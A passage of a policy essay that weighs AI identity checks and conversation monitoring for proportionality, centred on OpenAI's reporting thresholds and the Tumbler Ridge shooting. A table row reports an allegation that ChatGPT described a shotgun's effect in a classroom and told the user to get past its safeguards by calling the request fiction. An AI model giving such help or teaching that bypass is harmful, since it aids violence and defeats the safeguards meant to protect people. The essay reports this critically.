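The US threshold may count customers together, though. It applies to a whole data centre or to several linked ones, and Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing provided to "companies" from the listed countries. If their use is added together, ten small customers could jointly exceed the threshold. The data centre would then have to look into the ownership of nearly all its customers, including small ones, under a rule meant for large users.

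### Checks on organisations and vetted access

OpenAI justified its organisation check by pointing to the small minority of developers who deliberately break its usage policies. TechCrunch suggested at the time that the check might also be meant to stop competitors from copying models. That commercial aim would justify much less intrusion, so OpenAI should specify which of the two purposes the check serves. An employee's passport proves who the employee is but not what the organisation does, and an attacker can pass with a passport that isn't linked to earlier misuse. The check mainly makes repeated misuse harder, because a banned organisation needs another willing person with another document.

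A milder version would start with the company's registration number, which is public in many countries, and require a person's ID only if something doesn't match. This would spare most employees from giving a passport to a stranger so that their employer can use an API, but it would not help a programmer who works alone and has no company.

Vetted access is easier to justify, even though applicants must disclose more about themselves. The model is unusually dangerous, which strengthens the reason for checking, and few people apply. If the alternative is to withhold the model from everyone, the check gives some people access they would otherwise lack. The assessor should still compare it with releasing the model to everyone and blocking dangerous requests, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. That option requires no identity check, but it blocks legitimate security researchers along with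 attackers. Offering both seems better than either alone, since researchers can then choose between more help and more privacy.

Vetted access is weakest on legality. A company that selects users by hand can favour large customers over an independent researcher who has found more software flaws than most of them. Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals would reduce that risk. A state that required vetted access by law would have to provide these safeguards.

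### Checks on consumers

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical photo ID and a phone with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not copy the images but can view the records, for example to decide an appeal. It promises not to train models on them or share them for marketing. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the policy also covers facial geometry templates, which may count as biometric data under some American state laws.

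In Europe, the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone, and a "legitimate interest" is not enough to justify processing it. The company would usually need explicit consent, which is valid only if the user can refuse without losing the service. So users should have another way to pass the check, such as showing an ID without a face scan.

The check's main strength is that only users who trigger it have to identify themselves. But the triggers Anthropic gives are broad: use of "certain capabilities", "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. A translator who pays for Claude can't tell from this whether she will have to show her passport next month. A statute this vague would probably fail the legality step. Anthropic could keep the exact signals secret and still list the situations that trigger a check, such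 as opening a second account after a ban or paying with a stolen card.

Anthropic also can't rely fully on *Breyer*, because the law in that case made telephone companies store customers' names and numbers, but not a record of their calls. An AI company may hold both the name and the conversations, so Ranzoni's objection about the key is stronger here. Keeping the documents at Persona helps only if staff can't easily connect the two sets of records. Using Persona also gives thieves another target, as the theft of identity documents held for Discord showed.

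OpenAI's age prediction requires documents from far fewer people than the Texas law does, because most adults never have to prove their age, but its software assesses every user's habits. Suppose a billion adults use the service and the software misjudges 2% of them. Twenty million adults would then have to either accept a restricted chatbot or verify their age with a selfie. A night-shift nurse might be among them simply because she asks short questions at odd hours. The consequence is mild, so errors are more tolerable than in a system that closes accounts. OpenAI should publish how often adults successfully object, and also test the software on people whose age it knows, because many misjudged adults will not object.

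The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, proposed requiring proof of age from every chatbot user. *Paxton* gives this requirement only limited support. The Texas law covers websites where a large share of the content is unlawful for children to view, while most of what a chatbot produces is lawful for everyone. Checking every user's age would burden people who want help with homework or recipes in order to control a small part of the service. Checking age only when someone asks for sexual content would be closer to the law the Court upheld.

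### Proving one fact without giving a name

Identity checks are less intrusive if they cover fewer people, by applying only above a threshold or after a trigger, or if they reveal less about each person.

A digital ID can let people prove one fact about themselves without giving their name. A public authority signs a file with the holder's name, date of birth and other details, and the holder keeps it on a phone. With *selective disclosure*, the phone sends a website a single item, such as "over 18", along with proof that the authority signed it. But in simple versions the signature is the same each time, so two websites that compare records can recognise the same person. Authorities can avoid this by issuing a batch of files with different signatures and having the phone use each one once.

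A *zero-knowledge proof* solves the problem mathematically by letting the phone prove that it holds a validly signed date of birth more than 18 years in the past, without transmitting the date or the signature. The phone computes a fresh proof for each visit, so websites can't use the proofs to link visits.

That is enough for an age check but not for a ban. If every visit looks new, a banned user looks new too. A *pseudonym for each service* fixes this. The phone combines a secret in the credential with the name of the service:

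code = *f*(secret, service)

The function *f* always gives the same code for the same secret and service, but nobody can work out the secret from the code. Anthropic would see the same code every time a given person opened an account, and OpenAI would see a different code for that person. Either company could ban a code without learning the person's name. The authority must limit each person to one credential, or a banned user could get another.

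| Design | How ready it is in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold by computing power | The US uses one for chip licences; for identity checks it is a proposal | Small models can become capable with more computing at the time of use |
| Threshold by capability | In use for the strongest cyber models | Depends on tests that may miss an ability |
| Check triggered by risk | In use at Anthropic and, for age, at OpenAI | Wrong flags, and triggers that users can't foresee |
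| Selective disclosure | Technical standards exist, and some digital driving licences use it | Simple versions let websites link visits |
| Zero-knowledge proof of age | Early use; Google released open-source software for it in 2025 | Needs a digital ID and a suitable phone |
| Pseudonym for each service | Known to cryptographers for decades, but rare in consumer services | People can lend, sell or lose credentials |

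EU member states have to offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, so the supply of digital IDs should grow, but they will only help if AI companies accept them. Anthropic currently requires a physical document and refuses digital and mobile IDs, including mobile driving licences. It may have good reasons, since a photograph of a screen is easy to fake and the company has to handle documents from most countries. But a cryptographic signature is much harder to forge than a plastic card held up to a camera. As wallets spread, a company that still demands a whole passport to establish one fact will find it harder to pass the necessity step.

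These proofs suit age checks and bans, which are what most consumer checks are for, but they can't do everything an identity check does. If a user describes a plan to kill someone, the police can't find that user from a code. Compute providers have to know who owns a customer to apply export controls, so there is little point in hiding a large company's name.

### People without documents, and people who prefer not to show them

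The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have a document that doesn't work because it has expired, the camera can't read it, or they no longer resemble the photograph. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form, but another attempt doesn't help someone who has no passport.

Such failures are unevenly spread. India's official Economic Survey for 2016–17 cited estimated failure rates for Aadhaar authentication of 49% in the state of Jharkhand and 6% in Gujarat. Fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, so fingerprint checks tend to exclude old people and labourers. Checks that require a recent phone exclude people who can't afford one. In Korea, the judges considered the position of people without a registration number especially serious because they entirely lost the freedom to post, while everyone else lost only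 their anonymity.

A company can offer another way to verify identity, such as a video call or confirmation by a library or an employer, but this costs money and gives impostors another way to get access. The company could instead give unverified people a version with fewer dangerous abilities. That is reasonable for a tool that finds software flaws, since few people need one, but it would be a poor solution for a general assistant if schools and public offices come to expect people to use one.

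Many people who have identity documents have good reasons not to show them. Someone planning to leave a violent partner may want advice that nobody can trace to her, and an employee may want to know whether the boss's accounting is illegal before deciding to report it. The Korean judges valued anonymous speech because it lets people without power criticise those who have it. That reasoning doesn't apply directly here, because a question to a chatbot isn't public speech. But the judges also noted that people who only read a website can't harm anyone there, and most chatbot users are more like readers than publishers. This weakens the argument for identifying all of them, although a chatbot can help a reader do things that a website can't.

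People who need anonymity can run an open-weight model at home if they have the equipment and skill. The attackers whom the check was supposed to stop can do the same, and they are more likely to have both.

### A few hundred companies or a billion people

Suppose a compute provider checks 300 customers and records ten people at each, or 3,000 people in all, while an AI company checks 1.2 billion consumers. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of customers, the compute provider has three cases to resolve, probably by telephone. The AI company has 12 million, which would take its staff a million hours at five minutes per appeal.

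| Step | 300 large computing customers | Every chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A published threshold is easy to foresee | Also easy, if the rule covers everyone |
| Legitimate aim | Serious, if it concerns dangerous models or export controls | Can be equally serious |
| Suitability | Most customers above the threshold are relevant, though some will split their work | Some effect on repeat offenders; a court would probably accept it |
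| Necessity | Few milder options that still identify the owner | Many: triggers, limits on dangerous abilities, proofs without a name |
| Balancing | Small loss of privacy, mostly for companies | Loss of anonymity and exclusion on a huge scale, for a gain nobody has measured |

The two checks differ at the necessity and balancing stages. A universal check can have a clear legal basis and a genuine counter-terrorism purpose, and judges in Strasbourg and Seoul both accepted that identification is a suitable means even if some people evade it. Courts that follow *Breyer* might still uphold a minimal register of names. They would have less reason to do so if the company also kept the conversations, or if the law excluded everyone without an identity document.

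The number of people an identity check covers matters mainly because nearly everyone a universal check reaches poses no danger, and because a larger group includes more people for whom the loss is severe. The number alone doesn't determine whether the check is justified. In the Bridges case, Britain's Court of Appeal held that a negligible intrusion doesn't become weightier just because it affects many people.

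A narrow check can also become a general one without anyone deciding that it should. Korea's rule covered 35 websites in 2007. The government then lowered the threshold from 300,000 or 200,000 daily users to 100,000, and in 2009 the rule covered 153 websites. A check on computing power can widen in a similar way even if the threshold stays the same. Egan and Heim expected the computing used to train models to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold that only a handful of developers exceed today will catch ordinary firms in a few years. They therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly. A law could go further and let the duty to check identities lapse unless the government shows, at each review, that the customers covered still include the ones it is looking for.

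## Applying the test to conversation monitoring and reports to police

Conversation monitoring examines what a user writes, while an identity check establishes who the user is. Software first screens the conversation, then a person reads it, and the company closes the account. Finally, the company may tell the police, who could then visit the user's home.

Each of these stages is a separate interference and needs its own justification. Screening affects everyone, but only slightly. Reading affects far fewer people but exposes what they wrote to a stranger. Closing an account takes away a tool that someone may rely on, though the company can reverse the closure on appeal. The company can't take back a report to the police. Because the possible harm grows from stage to stage, evidence that justifies one stage, such as screening every message for threats, may not justify a later one, such as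 reporting a particular user.

### What the companies do

OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that when it detects users planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations and can ban their accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may tell the police. This passage appeared in the middle of a long post about mental health, and Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that it made many people furious.

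In April 2026 OpenAI said that its reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI now notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others. It applies this standard flexibly, so a user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

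On October 30 OpenAI announced some milder steps. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps give OpenAI options between doing nothing and banning the user. But OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, so a crime writer can't tell what would end a chat.

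The company also disclosed that it had made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries' police received the reports, how many led to an arrest or how many were mistaken. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised to include any of this information.

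OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its reports help. According to Rijo, one concerned a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and left in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's answers. The report may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. Either way, the police should have had both sides of the conversation, because the answers could show whether the man was writing a story or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

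OpenAI treats self-harm differently. In August 2025 it said it was not reporting such cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. ChatGPT directs people to a crisis line, and if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parents without showing them the conversation. In April 2026 it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact. This approach is sound at the necessity step, because a call from a trusted contact is less intrusive than a visit from the police and may well help more. People who expect the police may also stop telling anyone that they want to die. The policy is harder to apply when someone is a danger to both themselves and others.

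According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. In one case, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Few people would object to reporting such a threat, but a company is not a neutral judge of threats against its own chief executive. Google's general policy on government requests, which isn't specific to its Gemini chatbot, has long allowed the company to give an agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. OpenAI (2025) has a similar rule for emergencies in which the police request the information.

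### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. The company had a person review the account, then banned it. It considered telling the police but decided not to. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

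Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attack, when her name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

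OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Federal ministers summoned its representatives to Ottawa on February 24 and, according to The Logic, warned that they would change the law if the company did not quickly change its practice. Two days later, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the software's flagging thresholds. She also wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reports, and that under the new criteria it would report the June 2025 account. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police before the shooting.

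The software and the reviewers both found the first account, so the tragedy is weak evidence for screening or reading more conversations. The failures came at later stages, when Van Rootselaar got round the ban and nobody outside the company learned of the danger.

### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, according to Fortune (2026). The families of seven victims sued in California in April. On September 2, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed further complaints in federal court in San Francisco (Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). The province sued in the same court on September 21. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to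 share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Three days later, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it presented as parts of them. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources.

| Question | What OpenAI or the authorities have confirmed | What is alleged or disputed |
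|---|---|---|
| What did the software find? | A violation of the usage policy, in June 2025 | A lawsuit gives the category as "gun violence activity and planning" |
| What did the reviewers conclude? | OpenAI considered a report to the police and made none | Plaintiffs say the reviewers saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police |
| Who made the decision? | The investigators report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer | Plaintiffs say it was Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, and that Altman approved it; OpenAI denies that Lehane or public relations played any part |
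| What did ChatGPT answer? | Nothing | *Mother Jones* says it described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and explained how to get round its safeguards by calling the request fiction |
| Would a report have prevented the attack? | Nothing | The province says one telephone call could have |

The second and third rows matter most for preventing a repeat. If the reviewers judged that the case fell below the threshold, the threshold was probably wrong. If they recommended a report and managers overruled them, a new threshold would not help much, and the company would need a rule to stop people responsible for its reputation from blocking reports. In the statement NPR quotes, Kwon rejects the claims about Lehane but does not address whether the reviewers recommended a report.

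No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses, including police, doctors and school officials, and much of the evidence about causes are there (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). Sharma replies that the company made its decision in the United States. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. Mediation failed, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from it, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

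### Proposals for a Canadian law

Canada has no rule on what an AI company must do when it detects a dangerous user. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, regards this gap as the real institutional failure. Canada's privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. An online harms bill that might have been a starting point for such a rule lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

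*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two federal ministers, proposed bringing chatbots under a new version of that bill. Eby wants national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticises a system in which "the only people looking at safety systems" profit from them, and prefers a duty to report violent threats. In September, Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make someone accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, had been more cautious in April. He wanted to see OpenAI's information first and said that "hard cases make bad laws" (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

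In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, law professor Geist (2026) opposes lower thresholds for reporting users to the police. He expects them to encourage companies to watch users more closely, and to spread to email and text messages, since the companies that run those services also handle what people write. He would make companies publish their criteria and the number of reports they make each year, and let the government set a common standard if the criteria prove too strict. Publishing this information does not reduce users' privacy. It would not have made anyone call the police in June 2025, but the public could have debated the threshold before the shooting instead of afterwards.

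The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants AI companies to insist on a warrant before they give user data to the authorities. A company that reports a user on its own initiative bypasses this safeguard, because an officer reads the conversation before any judge has seen the evidence. Bypassing it is acceptable if someone may die within hours. If the threat could be months away, the company could send the police a short summary and let them ask a judge for access to the conversation. Some summaries would contain too little detail to persuade a judge, so the company should be able to add the passages that worried its reviewers.

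If a law set the threshold, the state would have to justify it. If the law required companies to search conversations as well as report them, those searches would lose the protection of *Rosenow* in American courts.

### Three thresholds for telling the police

A company could report a user only if an attack seems about to happen (an imminent threat). It could instead report anyone who seems to intend an attack and to be capable of carrying it out, no matter when it might happen (a credible threat). Or it could report any violent planning, without judging whether the user is serious.

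In the earlier screening example, 972 dangerous users and about 12,000 harmless ones remained flagged after a second review. A company that reported any violent planning would report all of them. Reporting only credible threats, or only imminent ones, would require a third review. Suppose a review for credible threats leaves 70% of the dangerous users and 5% of the harmless ones flagged, and a review for imminent threats leaves 20% and 0.5%.

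| Threshold | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Precision | Extra harmless users per extra dangerous one, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat | 194 | 60 | 76% | |
| Credible threat | 680 | 600 | 53% | 1.1 |
| Any violent planning | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% | 39 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing between thresholds. Lowering the threshold from imminent to credible threats adds 486 dangerous people and 540 harmless ones. Lowering it again to any violent planning adds only 292 dangerous people but 11,400 harmless ones.

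All the shares in the third review are invented, and the result depends on them. If reviewers looking for credible threats kept 20% of the harmless users instead of 5%, they would report 2,400 harmless people, and precision would fall to 22%. A company should therefore measure how well its reviewers recognise a credible threat before it adopts that threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its 200 reports in three months were right, so outsiders can't tell which row its practice resembles.

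At the legality step, "any violent planning" is less clear than it sounds because it could cover a novelist's outline. "Credible" leaves more to judgment, so the company should publish what counts, such as a named target, access to weapons or steps the user has already taken. OpenAI has done poorly on this step. Its public description in August 2025 referred to an imminent threat, and the company loosened its criteria sometime before February 2026. If it did so months earlier, as O'Leary's letter suggests, users could not have known which rule applied to them during that time.

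All three thresholds serve the legitimate aim of preventing killings. But a company that fears lawsuits also wants to protect itself, and like a bank, it is safest when it reports too much.

A report is suitable only if the police can act on it. The widest reporting threshold could make the serious cases hard to find among thousands of others. The narrowest misses people who talk about an attack long before they carry it out, when the police have the most time to prevent it.

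Under the necessity step, the best response depends on the kind of danger. If an attack is about to happen, nothing milder than a report is likely to be enough. If a teenager seems to be drifting towards violence but has no weapon and no date, the company might alert the parents or direct the teenager to a local service. A ban is a poor substitute. *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, an opinion article on the case, argues that OpenAI's ban left a person with violent ideas cut off from any help. The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second account.

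Balancing has to include the harm to people reported by mistake. OpenAI defended its earlier caution by warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup (2026)). The company had an interest in saying so, but the warning is true. New mothers, for example, sometimes have unwanted thoughts of hurting their baby, which horrify them and which they hardly ever act on. A mother who describes such thoughts to a chatbot needs reassurance and perhaps a doctor. If police come to her door instead, she may stop trusting anyone who could help, and other mothers who hear of it will keep their thoughts to themselves. In a country with brutal police, a mistaken report could do far more harm.

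On these assumptions, the credible-threat threshold is the easiest to defend, provided that a trained person reads the whole conversation before the company reports it and the company records the outcome of each report. The "any violent planning" threshold fails the balancing step, and probably the necessity step too.

### What each threshold would have done in this case

If the lawsuit describes the flag correctly, a company that reported any violent planning would almost certainly have reported Van Rootselaar. Whether a company that reported only credible threats would have done so depends on what the conversations contained. The plaintiffs say that the reviewers did find a credible threat, and OpenAI accepts that its current criteria would lead to a report.

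An imminent-threat threshold, read literally, would not have helped, because the attack was eight months away. Canada's Supreme Court has read "imminent" less literally. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man facing trial had told a psychiatrist he planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure, despite lawyer-client confidentiality, because the danger was clear, serious and imminent. It explained that a threat is imminent if it creates a sense of urgency, even if no one can say when the attack will come. A company that uses the word should say which meaning it intends.

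A report might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find Van Rootselaar, recognise the danger and take action that still had an effect in February. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, a report would have had a one-in-eight chance of stopping her. Even at those odds, the call would have been well worth making, since eight people died. But no one can claim more than the province did, that a call "could have" prevented the attack.

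### What one tragedy can show

The reviewers in June 2025 did not know what the families know now, that the user would go on to kill. Suppose that 1,000 accounts that year looked equally alarming and only one of the users went on to kill. Any rule that reports that user also reports the other 999, and newspapers won't write about them. If people judge thresholds only by the attacks that a company failed to report, they will always favor the lowest threshold, because it misses the fewest. By the same reasoning, if police shot and killed a harmless user after a mistaken report, that one death would prove that companies should never report anyone.

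The shooting is still useful evidence, even though it is a single case. Mass shootings are so rare that no company will have a large sample, so it has to learn what it can from each one. This one shows that a threshold tied to a date can exclude someone who remains dangerous for months. It also shows that the system for catching returning users missed one of the people it was most important to catch. Both findings hold regardless of how alarming the messages look in hindsight.

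The families' complaint is also stronger than a demand that a company predict the future. The lawyer Lee describes the province's case as being that OpenAI's own people identified the danger, knew whom to call, and were told to stand down. If that is true, the low base rate is a weak excuse, because trained staff had already picked this user out from the many who were merely angry or curious. Kwon replies that the investigators make very hard decisions conscientiously. That may also be true, but it doesn't answer this complaint.

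To measure the effect of its new criteria, OpenAI could take 1,000 accounts that it flagged for violence in 2025 and have reviewers who don't know what happened next apply both the old criteria and the new ones. The difference in the number of accounts reported would show how many more people the company now reports in order to catch a case like this one. The police could add how many of the users reported since the change they already knew about and how many turned out to be harmless.

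### A therapist's duty to warn

American law already requires some people who learn of a threat in confidence to act on it. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar briefly, found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

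Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

The comparison with OpenAI is fair in that once trained staff have read a user's messages and found a credible threat, the company knows something that could save a life and that hardly anyone else knows. It can't then claim to be like a telephone company that only carries calls. But in *Tarasoff* the police received a warning, and the killing still happened. The court cared about protecting the victim, which takes more than reporting a threat.

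The comparison with therapists fails in other respects. A therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask what a remark meant, while a reviewer has only text, some of it fiction. A therapist can also see the patient more often or arrange a hospital stay, while a company that bans a user loses contact with them. Unlike the threat against Tatiana Tarasoff, many threats in chatbot conversations don't identify a victim, so the company has no one to warn and can turn only to the police.

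The share of people who are dangerous also differs greatly. The software in the screening example was right about only one flagged user in 1,100. If one person in 100 were dangerous, as might be true of patients who threaten someone while talking to a therapist, the same software would be right about nine in ten of the people it flagged. A duty that works well in therapy could therefore produce mostly mistakes if it applied to every flag on a chatbot.

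Lee calls failure to warn a real legal theory but a difficult one. The California court based the therapist's duty on a special relationship with the patient, and a judge would have to decide whether a company has anything similar with a user it has never met. If companies were liable only for threats they had noticed, they could avoid liability by monitoring less. If they were also liable for threats they should have noticed, they would have to read more and would report almost anything. California's legislature later protected therapists from such liability by limiting it to cases in which the patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A similar limit for AI companies would keep most harmless users from being reported, but it would not cover someone who plans to attack a school but names nobody.
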